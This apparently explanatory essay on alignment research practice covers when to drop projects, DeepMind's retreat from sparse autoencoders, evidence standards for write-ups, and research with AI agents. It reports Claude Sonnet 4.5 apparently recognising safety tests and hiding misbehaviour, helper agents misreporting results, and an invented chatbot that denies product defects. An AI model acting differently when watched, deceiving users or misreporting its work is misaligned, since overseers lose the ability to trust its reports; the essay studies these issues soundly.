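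A similar calculation shows when sprints are worthwhile. Suppose one project in five is good, and a researcher needs ten weeks to complete a project and find out whether it is. If she completes them all, she needs 50 weeks per success on average. Suppose instead that she reviews each project after a two-week sprint and continues only those that look promising, which include 60% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones. She loses 40% of the good projects but needs only 30 weeks per success.

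If only 20% of good projects look promising after two weeks, she would need 74 weeks per success under the same rule, so she would do better to finish every project. The two approaches take equal time when the figure is about 31%. Nanda's experiments are so short that a good project has hundreds of chances to show promise within a sprint, while one of Schulman's might still have nothing to show by then. Both could be right about their own fields, and a researcher can choose between their advice by asking what fraction of successful projects like hers looked promising after two weeks.

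### How Google DeepMind's team cut back a research programme

Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has publicly described a decision of this kind on a much larger scale. The team spent most of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), a popular technique for making a model's internal workings readable.

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates this list *x* as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary, *x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a fixed direction and almost all the weights *f* are zero. It is trained to reconstruct *x* accurately while using few entries. Researchers hoped that each entry would match one concept that a person could name.

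In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. The team had a metric to improve, for how well an SAE could reconstruct activations in an interpretable way, but no good evidence that improving it made the technique more useful. They made progress when they began to ask what they could do with SAEs.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the result. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. This difficulty is realistic because people who misuse a model keep inventing new wordings. The team expected SAEs to help because a detector built on real concepts should be harder to mislead with superficial features of its training examples.

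The baseline was a *linear probe*, one of the simplest tools in the field. It multiplies each number in *x* by a fitted weight, adds the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. The probe did very well on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A detector using the single best SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. A detector using about 20 entries could fit it, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

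The team also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, and it too did worse on unfamiliar requests. The reconstruction had apparently lost some of the information the task needed. This is close to the kind of argument Steinhardt wants, because it applies to any detector built on those SAEs, however well tuned.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested the technique more broadly, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They looked at conditions where concepts might be especially helpful, namely few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar test data. For each task they chose the most promising method from a toolkit of standard baselines, then repeated the choice with SAE-based detectors added. If SAEs were useful, the larger toolkit should have scored higher, but it gave no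 consistent improvement.

SAEs at first seemed good at finding misleading patterns in data and spotting poor datasets, but Kantamneni and Engels then got similar results with simple methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that this happened repeatedly. The researchers wanted SAEs to win and were fooled by promising results, but the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong baseline. The second project usefully extends the first, but it isn't an independent check because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

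Google DeepMind's team responded by giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment". They kept SAEs as a tool and didn't advise everyone else to stop.

### Was it the right test?

The most obvious objection is that the task favoured the simpler method. Researchers can name and label harmful intent in advance, whereas much of the appeal of SAEs is that they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Nanda has since said that SAEs are "pretty great" for suggesting explanations of unexpected behaviour, but do worse than simple methods when the researcher already knows which concept she wants to detect or change. The results are therefore a better reason to stop using SAEs to detect known concepts than to abandon them altogether, which fits the team's partial withdrawal fairly well.

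Another objection is that the team drew too narrow a lesson. In an online exchange about the decision, one researcher argued that strong baselines should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, not only of SAEs. Searching the training data by meaning had done well in a contest to uncover a model's hidden goal, and deleting gendered words had worked well to make a classifier of biographies less biased. Neither method looks inside the model. If simple methods like these often match interpretability, switching from one interpretability technique to another isn't a big enough change.

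This objection is weaker for harmful intent, because the linear probes do read the model's internals, but it still applies to the other two tasks. It also raises a general problem for anyone deciding whether to switch. A failed experiment may be evidence against a technique, the whole field or one choice of task, and a researcher who blames the wrong one will change too little or too much.

Later evidence supports the team's distrust of its original measure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding the right features.

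### Proxy tasks and a two-week limit

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had largely given up on completely reverse-engineering a model and would choose problems differently. Nanda explained in his talk that the team starts from what would have to go well for very capable AI to be safe, then keeps the problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage and where experiments on today's models can give an answer.

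For each problem they name a long-term goal and a *proxy task*, something measurable they can attempt now that should track progress towards the goal. One of his goals is to make models believe that nobody is testing them. His example of success comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers used a method much simpler than an SAE. They took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from believing that it was in a test, so they could measure its behaviour again.

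The team lets a researcher start out of curiosity, without a proxy task, in a setting that seems fruitful, such as the records of Gemini 3's reinforcement learning, and investigate whatever looks strange. After about two weeks, a limit that Nanda calls aggressive, she has to look for an objective task that could show whether she has found something true and useful. If she can't find one, she tries another approach to the problem or moves to a different problem.

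This rule is stricter than Nanda's sprint rule for newcomers, who need only judge whether a project seems promising. The added strictness makes sense after 2024, when a capable team could spend months improving a measure that looked like progress. But reconstruction quality was objective too, so an objective measure helps only if it tracks something the researcher cares about. Nanda asks for a measure that is objective and tracks something that matters, though nobody can fully check whether a task on today's models is a good stand-in for a problem with future ones.

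As calculated earlier, the two-week limit will also cause teams to drop good projects that take months to show anything. A team that selects problems for measurable progress on current models may never start them. Nanda doesn't report how many projects the limit saved or ended. His evidence is a before-and-after comparison of one team, which learned more from proxy tasks than from its previous approach.

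### Evidence from start-ups and laboratories

Nobody appears to have randomly assigned alignment researchers to different stopping rules. The closest experiments studied entrepreneurs, who also have to decide whether an idea is bad or just needs more work.

Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups. Both received ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The treated group also learned to write down a theory of why the idea should work, derive predictions from it and test them rigorously, while the others followed their intuition. In data collected 16 times over about a year, treated start-ups performed better and were more likely to move to a different idea, but no more likely to drop out in the early stages.

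Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) then pooled four randomised trials covering 759 firms in a replication with the same title. This time, the training made entrepreneurs more likely to abandon an idea. Trained firms also tended to make a few major changes of direction, rather than none or many.

Because both groups had training, extra attention from instructors is unlikely to explain the difference, and random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any guide offers. The result supports testing predictions before deciding whether to stop, which Steinhardt and Nanda both recommend, but it doesn't help determine whether two weeks is a good limit. Abandoning more ideas is a benefit only if those ideas were bad, and the trials can't show how each would have turned out. The effect on alignment researchers may also be smaller, since many of them already know how to test a hypothesis,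 though they may not be in the habit of doing so for their own projects.

Boston University reports that Timothy Simcoe and his co-authors studied successful and abandoned open-source software projects. Simcoe disputes that research and development needs relentless optimism, which he says "can be very costly". He thinks starting over may be more productive than putting more time into a weak idea. The study was observational, so it can't separate the effect of quitting from the quality of the ideas people quit.

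Zhuo (2022), in *Exploit or Explore*, asked how laboratories divide their effort between promising projects and unfamiliar ones. The laboratories belonged to a $1.3 billion US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme, which ran from 2000 to 2015 and aimed to work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Each protein was one project. The data cover 961,260 experimental trials on 335,553 proteins, and 98% of the trials failed.

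The laboratories tried 71% of the proteins only once and fewer than 4% more than ten times. Since only 2% of all trials succeeded, at least nine in ten of the proteins tried once must have failed. One failure is weak evidence against a protein when nearly all trials fail, but dropping the protein could still be sensible, because the next one took about the same resources to try and looked just as promising.

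Zhuo modelled these choices with an *upper confidence bound*, a score that adds a bonus for uncertainty to a project's estimated payoff. In its textbook form, the score is *m* + *c*√(ln *t*/*n*), where *m* is the project's average result so far, *n* is the number of trials on that project, *t* is the number of trials on all projects and *c* sets the strength of the bonus. If *t* is 1,000 and *c* is 0.1, a project that succeeded in 4 of 100 trials scores 0.066, while one that failed in all of its 4 trials scores 0.131, so the less familiar project gets the next trial. If that project kept failing, its bonus would shrink and it would fall behind after about 16 failures in total.

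Zhuo fitted a version of this model to the four largest laboratories and reproduced their actual output to within 10%. In a simulation without the bonus, the laboratories published 51% fewer structures and received 57% fewer citations. These large effects come from the model, not from laboratories that stopped exploring. The simulation also compared extensive exploration with none, so it can't be used to determine how much exploration is best.

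For alignment research, the study supports reserving some time for unfamiliar directions, such as the day a week Schulman suggests, but it gives much weaker support for dropping a project after one failure. The laboratories had a huge supply of similar proteins, and they fed the results of each trial into software that predicted which later trials would succeed, so a failure on one protein helped with the next. An alignment researcher who moves from monitoring coding agents to studying dishonest reasoning can reuse much less of what she learned. Even among proteins, Zhuo could fit the laboratories' choices only by assuming that older projects lose value over time, partly because knowledge of a project stays with the people who worked on it.

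## When is a result ready to write up?

*How I Think About My Research Process* recommends starting the write-up once the researcher is fairly convinced by the evidence that her hypothesis is true or false. Before publishing, she should have evidence that would persuade a sceptical observer.

Nanda says publishing requires more evidence because readers are harder to convince than the researcher and haven't seen what she saw. She may have read hundreds of a chatbot's answers and watched a dozen variants fail, but readers have only what she puts on the page.

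The two thresholds can be far apart. Suppose a researcher gives her hypothesis even odds, then gets a result that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. She is now 90% confident. A sceptic who started at 10% is only at 50%, and he needs a second result of the same strength to reach 90%.

A second result counts as full additional evidence only if it doesn't share the flaws of the first. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda suggests asking how well one could predict the second result from the first. If one could predict it very well, the second experiment adds little, however large it is.

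### From a pile of results to a few claims

Projects rarely feel finished, so Nanda suggests that researchers start by listing everything they have learned. They then show the list to someone else, ask what interests that person, and consider which items they would be comfortable defending. From the list they choose one to three specific claims that fit a common theme, and one to three key experiments for each. Everything else goes into an appendix or gets dropped, because readers will remember only a few sentences.

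His own paper on *grokking* is an example. Grokking happens when a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. The paper makes two claims. The first is that the researchers had worked out the whole algorithm that a tiny network used for a kind of addition. They supported this by analysing the network's weights and activations and by intervening on them. The second is that the algorithm forms gradually, well before the sudden improvement. To support this, they designed measures of the algorithm's formation and showed that these changed before the network's performance on new examples improved.

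Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who moved into machine learning, says in *How to win a best paper award* (2026) that a paper should have exactly one idea, because he thinks readers who meet several will remember none. He writes that idea down well before he starts drafting.

The wording of a claim determines how much evidence it needs. "X can happen" needs only one good example, while "X generally happens" requires a range of models and settings. Nanda says he has never seen a convincing guarantee in deep learning. A researcher whose evidence falls short can run more experiments or make a weaker claim, and making the weaker claim is often a better use of time.

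### Checking one claim

In this invented example, a researcher wants to publish the claim that "training method X reduces deceptive answers". The checks come from Nanda's guide.

Her chatbot plays a sales assistant whose instructions mention a product defect. The chatbot is counted as deceptive if it denies the defect when a customer asks whether the product has any faults. Method X fine-tunes the chatbot on 2,000 sample conversations in which the assistant first writes a private note of the facts it knows, then answers honestly. On 500 held-out conversations, deceptive answers fall from 30% to 9%. She is fairly convinced, so she starts writing and works through these checks as she writes.

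1. *Does the claim go further than the evidence?* She has tested one chatbot in one kind of conversation. To keep the original wording she would have to test other models and other kinds of deception, such as a chatbot hiding its own mistakes. She decides to narrow the claim to this chatbot and to denials of known defects.
2. *Could a bug have produced the result?* Nanda tries to re-implement key experiments from scratch, or to get the same evidence by another route. She has relied on a second model to label the answers, so she labels 100 of them herself. She disagrees with it on three, which is far too few to explain a fall of 21 points.
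3. *Would it happen again?* With 500 conversations, the margin of error on the fall is about ±5 points, but this doesn't cover luck in training. She trains the chatbot four more times from different random starting points and gets 15%, 10%, 14% and 12%. The average of the five runs is 12%, give or take 3 points, so her first run was the luckiest.
4. *Does it beat what people would otherwise do?* She adds a sentence to the untrained chatbot's instructions, telling it not to mislead customers, and deceptive answers fall to 27%. But she spent two weeks adjusting X and five minutes on the sentence. After a day of trying other wordings on separate questions, she gets the baseline down to 20%. Even her worst run of X beats that, but X's average advantage has shrunk from 15 points to 8.
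5. *Which part does the work?* An *ablation* removes one component to see what it contributed. She trains five chatbots on the same conversations without the private notes, and they average 13%. The one-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so she has no evidence that the notes help, although they were the new idea in X.
6. *Could the evidence be right and the claim still be wrong?* Reading the answers, she notices that the trained chatbot often says it would have to check. She counts these evasions and finds that they have risen from 3% to 14%, while honest answers have risen only from 67% to 74%. Of the 18-point fall in deception, 11 points turned into evasion and 7 into honesty. She also tries products with no defects, in case the chatbot now confesses to everything, and finds that it doesn't.

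She can now defend a different claim. After training with X, this chatbot denied known defects in about 12% of sales conversations, compared with 30% before training and 20% with the best instruction she found. More than half of the drop came from evasive answers, and the private notes made no detectable difference. This claim is less exciting than the original, but a developer who reads it will know to leave out the notes and watch for evasion.

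Researchers could keep checking a result indefinitely, because a determined critic can always ask for another experiment. Carlini tries to run the experiment a sceptical reader would ask for before anyone asks, and has sometimes spent several hours to change a "sometimes" to a "usually". But he also warns against running every experiment related to the idea. Nanda accepts that after a reasonable effort researchers may have to move on and risk having missed an explanation, though he wants them to verify at least 75% of the experiments worth mentioning.

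He has missed an alternative explanation himself. In a study of small networks, he predicted from mathematical theory, before he had the main evidence, which algorithm a network would follow. The evidence seemed to confirm his prediction and he felt very confident, but later work found that a different algorithm, based on related mathematics, explained the results.

### How strong should the statistics be?

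Researchers often summarise statistical strength with a *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least this striking by chance alone. Many fields accept *p* < 0.05. Nanda advises against that threshold. He would be sceptical of exploratory results with *p* above 0.001, because a researcher who is exploring has so many hypotheses to choose from.

He cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. When the original *p*-value was 0.005 or less, 74% of the findings replicated, compared with 28% when it was between 0.005 and 0.05.

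This is because real effects seldom produce borderline results. Suppose a test detects a real effect 80% of the time at the 0.05 level. A real effect will then give a borderline *p*-value, between 0.01 and 0.05, about 21% of the time. Chance alone will do so 4% of the time, so a borderline result is only about five times as likely when the effect is real. A *p*-value below 0.01 is about 59 times as likely when the effect is real. If one in ten of a researcher's hunches is true, a borderline result raises the probability that a particular hunch is true to 37%, and a result below 0.01 raises it to 87%.

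Nanda notes that tests of this kind are fairly rare in machine learning. A low *p*-value would not have helped the researcher with the sales assistant. Her first comparison, 30% against 9%, already had a *p*-value far below 0.001, but it came from the luckiest of five runs, lacked a baseline and counted evasive answers as honest.

### What audits of published papers find

Many published papers would not pass these checks. For example, as mentioned earlier, most of the articles on machine learning for fluid equations used weak baselines.

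Another common problem is that outsiders can't repeat the experiment. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes an AI system that checks papers and tries to reproduce their results. Across 40 papers, it found about 44 experimental claims per paper and turned about 15 of them into plans for rerunning an experiment. It ran no commands for 47% of the plans, most often because the paper's code repository didn't explain how to run the code.

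For the papers that had been selected for talks or spotlights at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, the system ran 132 of 167 plans, and 19 gave the reported number. For a set of papers written by AI, it ran 18 of 86 plans, and 13 gave the reported number. Out of all the plans, 11% matched for the ICML papers and 15% for the AI-written papers. Counting only the plans that ran makes the AI-written papers look far more reliable, at 72% against 14%.

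These figures are weak evidence of how many of the papers are wrong, because an AI system can also fail through its own mistakes. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), another such system, Faraday, failed to replicate several results that its developers were confident were rigorous and honestly reported. The missing instructions are better evidence of a fault in the papers, although an experienced human might have worked out some of them.

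Reproducibility problems are easy to fix. Nanda recommends making sure the code runs on a fresh machine, writing a guide that links to the data and model weights, and including a notebook that demonstrates the main parts. Asking a colleague to follow the guide without help would reveal most of the gaps in an afternoon.

The evidence is thinner for alignment research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports a pilot audit of ten papers, which he coded alone. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met his standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

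Navaie considers the last finding the most informative. Finding none in ten papers means the true rate could still be as high as 28%, which he considers low enough to show that the practice isn't common. But a paper normally appears before anyone outside the team can replicate it, so it could hardly cite a replication of its own main result. Counting how many papers are replicated within two years would be a fairer test. Navaie is now coding a sample of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

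His finding on limitations is more useful to someone writing a paper. In a separate audit of eight alignment papers, he found almost no structured records of what remained uncertain or numerical estimates of the remaining risk. So alignment researchers routinely admit that their results have limits but rarely say how large those limits are. A reader learns much more from "we checked 100 labels by hand and disagreed with three" than from "our labels may contain errors".

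Results on language models also go out of date. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines whether a published result for an older model, such as GPT-3.5, tells readers what AI can do now, and calls for papers to report the model version and how the researchers drew out its abilities. The researcher with the sales assistant should name the exact version of her chatbot in the claim itself, because readers may otherwise apply her 12% to a later version she didn't test.

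### How early to start writing

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez allows two to four weeks or more for writing a paper, with first papers at the longer end. Much of that time is spent on experiments, because researchers discover as they write which ones they still need to run for their main results to make sense. Nanda tells the people he supervises to start writing a month before a conference deadline for much the same reason, and says that people often don't really understand their project until they write it up.

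The checks on method X required nine extra training runs, four to repeat X and five for the ablation. These would take nine nights on a machine that can do only one run at a time. If the researcher finishes a full draft halfway through a 20-day month, she has time for about ten overnight runs to fill the gaps, compared with only two if she finishes it two days before the deadline.

Nanda's two criteria for when to start writing can also conflict, because a researcher may not be convinced of her result a month before the deadline. He says that a researcher who discovers while writing that things are messier than she thought may have to go back to testing or even exploring, which can mean missing the conference.

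Some researchers recommend starting to write much earlier than a month before the deadline. Michael Black, who directs a department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and has written about 400 papers, tells his students to write a bad first draft "very early". In *Writing a good scientific paper*, he says they can write the introduction before they have any results, since this organises their thoughts. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse passes on similar advice to biomedical trainees, saying they can describe their planned experiments and how they will analyse the data. *When should you stop doing science and start writing a paper?* (2013) recommends waiting for one result. It says that graduate students who think writing comes after the science struggle to convince themselves that they have done enough.

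*What I've Learnt So Far About Writing Research Papers* says it is probably too early to write if the research isn't yet interesting and complete enough to tell others about. It warns that its approach seems to contradict most advice.

Writing early is a low-effort way to find out whether a project makes sense. Before doing any of the research, Carlini often writes the conclusion he would like to publish, assuming every experiment turns out as he hopes. If he can only repeat the results and can't say why they matter, he drops the project.

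The danger is that a researcher becomes attached to the story she has written. Nanda advises building a paper around a narrative, but he considers this attachment one of the main traps, because it tempts people to ignore results that don't fit. If the researcher with the sales assistant had written an introduction about private notes in her first week, she would have had a reason not to run the ablation. Black's advice may increase the temptation, since he tells students to structure a paper like a quest, with a goal, an obstacle and a clever idea that overcomes it. That structure suits his field, computer vision, where a typical paper presents a method that works. It is a poor fit for research into whether a chatbot deceives people, because finding that it doesn't is also a good result.

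None of these authors tested their advice by comparing early writers with late ones, so the choice has to rest on the arguments. They favour different amounts of writing at different stages:

- During exploration, a log is enough. Perez starts a document when he starts running experiments and adds plots and observations as they come in. A draft paper would need rewriting every week.
- When the researcher has a hypothesis to test, she can draft the question, the method and an empty results table. None of these depends on the answer, and writing them also produces most of a preregistration.
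- She can also write two short abstracts, one for each outcome. If she can't make the negative one sound worth reading, she has learned something about the project, and she is less committed to the positive one.
- Full prose can wait until the results have stopped changing. *Three-phase Paper Writing* (2017) keeps a paper as an outline until the method is final and only the remaining experiments are left to run.

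*Three-phase Paper Writing* also leaves the abstract until nearly the end, because a finished paper is easier to summarise. Nanda puts it first, as a test of whether the researcher can state her claims in a few sentences, and expects her to return to it. She can follow both pieces of advice if she is willing to throw the first version away.

### A conference paper, a preprint or a blog post?

Nanda says that the form of a write-up doesn't really matter, and that a blog post is fine if it clearly presents evidence strong enough to inform someone's opinion. Perez usually writes a paper for arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review. Carlini suggests a workshop paper or a blog post for a project that worked but turned out less important than hoped, to get some value from it without spending months on it.

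The researcher can publish a weak result early in a less formal format if she says how weak it is, because the format doesn't make the evidence stronger. After her first week, she could honestly have written a blog post saying "One training run suggests that X reduces false denials", and colleagues might have asked about evasive answers before she paid for nine more runs.

Nanda's main concern is that aiming for a conference from the start can lead researchers to choose questions that look good over ones that matter, and to collect evidence that reviewers like instead of finding out what is true. In his experience, reviewers undervalue careful replications and prefer work that feels new and exciting. Carlini agrees that nobody should go into research to write a conference paper, but he thinks reviewers are more likely to accept marginal, boring papers than truly interesting ones.

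Nanda supports his low opinion of peer review with an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, in which two separate groups of reviewers judged some of the same papers. He considers the results poor. Disagreement between reviewers shows that their decisions are partly luck, but not that they favour the wrong questions, which his warning assumes. Researchers therefore have less reason to change a project to please reviewers, since the paper may be rejected anyway.

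He recognises that he can care less about acceptance than most of his readers, for whom a first or second conference paper may matter a lot. His compromise is to do the best science possible for most of the project, then package it for a conference at the end. If the packaging made the paper worse, the researcher can undo those changes in the version she posts online.

A conference paper also has little room for much of what a researcher learned, such as which settings were hard to find, what she misunderstood for months and what she suspects the explanation is. Nanda thinks this is often the most valuable part of a project. He puts it in an appendix or an accompanying blog post, where he doesn't have to defend every sentence.

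### Is a failed idea worth publishing?

Steinhardt is much less keen than most people on publishing negative results, because one failed attempt is such weak evidence against an idea. He makes an exception when the researcher can explain the failure, and thinks journals and conferences already accept such papers.

*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* is more favourable to negative results. Nanda considers negative results on promising hypotheses and well-done failed replications of popular papers valuable because they change what a reader should believe. Unlike Steinhardt, he thinks many reviewers don't value them. Navaie likewise lists weak incentives to report negative results among the problems of mainstream AI research.

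Nanda and Steinhardt agree more on what makes a failure informative. Nanda also points out that a project can fail through incompetence or bad luck, so readers need evidence that the researcher was competent. Researchers can provide this by running the same code on a problem where the method is known to work, or by showing that another method succeeds on the same task. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders were convincing partly because a simple probe did well on the same data, which showed that the task was possible. This kind of evidence is often easier to get than the explanation Steinhardt asks for.

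The practical argument for publishing is that it saves other people from repeating the work. If a blog post takes two days to write and stops one other group from spending two weeks on the same dead end, it saves eight working days overall. People within the same organisation can also repeat each other's work. *Ways research teams fail*, a blog post by the software company Antithesis, lists rediscovering dead ends among the ways that teams lose knowledge.

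Reporting a dead end saves other researchers work only if the idea really doesn't work. If it would have worked with a different learning rate, a post titled "X doesn't work" may discourage the person who would have found the right one. Steinhardt's objection is therefore strongest against general verdicts and much weaker against a record of what someone tried. If a post gives the model, the settings, the number of runs and the results, the next researcher can avoid repeating those attempts and try others.

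The researcher with the sales assistant can report her negative result in two sentences and one row of a table. She can't explain why the private notes didn't help, but she trained five chatbots with them and five without, and both groups became much less deceptive than the original. She should include the margin of error, about ±4 points on the difference, so that readers know the notes might still have a small effect.

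## Does the advice hold when AI agents write the code and run the experiments?

Most of the guides assume that a person writes the code for each experiment, and Perez gives the speed of that work a 45% weight when he judges a collaborator. In a later comment on his guide, a reader asked whether that weight still makes sense, arguing that anyone with a research agent can now turn an idea into experiments quickly, so the hard part is keeping the project on course and recognising which results are useful.

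### One result per write-up

*Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* describes one way of working with agents. The researcher plans a single unit of work and gives an agent the background it needs. The agent writes the code, runs the experiment on a rented machine and drafts a report while the researcher does something else. She then reviews the work and edits the report until it matches what she thinks.

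Each unit of work produces a short write-up of one main result. It explains what the agent did, why the result is interesting and perhaps what to try next. It should be clear to someone who knows the field but not the experiment, and to the researcher herself a few months later. The idea comes from the *pull request* in software engineering, a set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. Because the units are small, each one finishes in a reasonable time, and the researcher can then change her priorities.

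In the example of the chatbot that abandons right answers, one write-up might cover only whether the chatbot caves more often to an objection with a fake reason than to a bare objection. The write-up should start with the two rates of caving, then describe the experiment, and then interpret the results. This order lets the researcher form her own view before she reads the agent's.

For a complicated experiment, the post describes asking the agent for a single file that reproduces the main result, then reading the file from top to bottom and running it. Here the file would load the questions, send the objections, score the replies and print the two rates. A mistake is easier to spot in a hundred lines than in a large project. But if the agent copies a faulty scoring rule into the short file, the numbers will match and still be wrong. A stronger check is to give a fresh agent the written description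 without the code and see whether it gets the same result.

The author also wants experiment code to have five properties.

| Property | Meaning | Use in the caving experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same script with the same settings gives the same output | If a rate changes, something in the code or data has changed |
| Resumability | A failed run can continue without repeating finished work | A crash at 3 a.m. doesn't waste the night |
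| Visibility | The researcher can easily see what is running, what failed and why | She notices that 60 of 300 questions returned errors |
| Persistence | Outputs are easy to save and reuse | She can apply a new scoring rule to old replies |
| Lineage | Every saved output has a record of how the code produced it | After finding a bug, she can list the results it affected |

An experiment is hard to repeat exactly when it uses a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, because the same prompt can get different replies. Saving the replies makes the later steps repeatable.

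In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said language models were pretty good at junior-level work and quite bad at expert work, and added that junior people aren't perfectly reliable either. Because models tend to flatter, he asks for feedback in a way that makes criticism the pleasing response, for example by saying that a friend wants brutal honesty about a draft. He also thinks people use models too passively. He often summarises a paper himself and has the model correct him, instead of asking it for a summary. A researcher could similarly write down what she thinks an agent's numbers show before she reads its interpretation.

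### Review becomes the bottleneck

The researcher who wrote the tips finds that reviewing agents' work now takes more time than anything else. Suppose a researcher used to spend 60% of her time on implementation. An agent that did all of it would make her at most 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4). If reviewing the agent's work takes a third of the time she saved, she would be only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6).

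Running more agents won't raise that limit. If four agents each finished a write-up every two hours, they would produce 16 in an eight-hour day, and reviewing each for half an hour would take the whole day. The author runs several agents at once but finds constant switching tiring, and sees no need to keep them all busy, especially when it isn't clear what to try next.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where output grew faster than review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. Other things changed over the same period, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's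 output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46.

The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. As a result, the number of pull requests without a written comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

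Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, but He and colleagues say only that they found no sudden drop in quality. Their measures would miss defects that take longer to appear. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, and its developers chose when to adopt them, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

Skipping review is even riskier in research, because experiments often fail silently and no customer will complain. If nobody reads the chatbot's replies, the mistake may never be found.

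### When can checking wait?

Since most of the author's work is exploratory, the tips recommend a brief check for major mistakes and a full check only once other work depends on the result. If a full check takes two hours, fully checking 40 write-ups takes 80 hours, but fully checking only the five that other work depends on takes ten. This approach also fits Nanda's view that believing something false for a few days of exploration does little harm.

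But the five that matter are more likely than average to be wrong, because researchers usually build on striking results, and bugs often produce those. Suppose 10 of 100 write-ups contain a serious error, and half of those look striking, while only a tenth of the 90 sound ones do. Then 5 of the 14 striking results, or 36%, are wrong. The researcher therefore shouldn't skip the full check just because the agent has been right nine times out of ten.

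Waiting to check a result is riskier when the result affects later work without anyone noticing. If an agent reports that a warning doesn't reduce caving, the researcher will probably drop the idea. Because no later work obviously depends on the result, she never checks it, and she may abandon a good idea because of a typo. A negative result needs a full check before she gives up on an idea she had good reason to believe in.

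Shared code can spread an error too. Suppose long objections sometimes exceed a length limit, so a fifth of the chatbot's replies come back empty. The agent's scoring script counts an empty reply as holding firm because it contains no wrong answer. The write-up reports that long objections cause less caving, and three later experiments with the same script give the same result. The researcher now has four results that seem to support each other but are all affected by the same bug. If she had read ten random replies on the first day, she would have had an 89% chance of seeing an empty one.

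The author also keeps finished write-ups where future agents can read them for background. This saves explanation, but an agent may then rely on a result that no person has checked. The researcher can label each write-up as checked or unchecked and require agents to list the unchecked results they used. Without a record of lineage here too, she can't tell which conclusions to withdraw if one of those results turns out to be wrong.

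*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends this concern to agents that do alignment research on their own successors. It argues that both humans and agents could miss systematic errors in the work, because alignment research involves many loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers would then be confident that a system was aligned when it wasn't. The paper discusses a future research programme and doesn't measure current ones, but it suggests a limit to using one agent to check another, since both may miss the same errors.

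### Agents with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how far agents can get without a researcher to steer them. They took research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble a model's training data.

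For each question, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and rented computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper on a conference scale from 1 to 6. The persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Humans helped only with things like fixing a bug in the surrounding software, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer prose.

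The agents were much worse at deciding what the results meant. Their early hypotheses resembled the original researchers', but the agents rejected these after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it was looking for didn't exist. One grader called this "a huge leap".

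These pilots were careless, and the agents could have afforded better ones, since each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget. An AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

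They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the papers look better. Helper agents did misreport results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught the error each time. So one agent can catch another's factual errors. The poor choice of data did more damage, and it remained through dozens of rounds of review.

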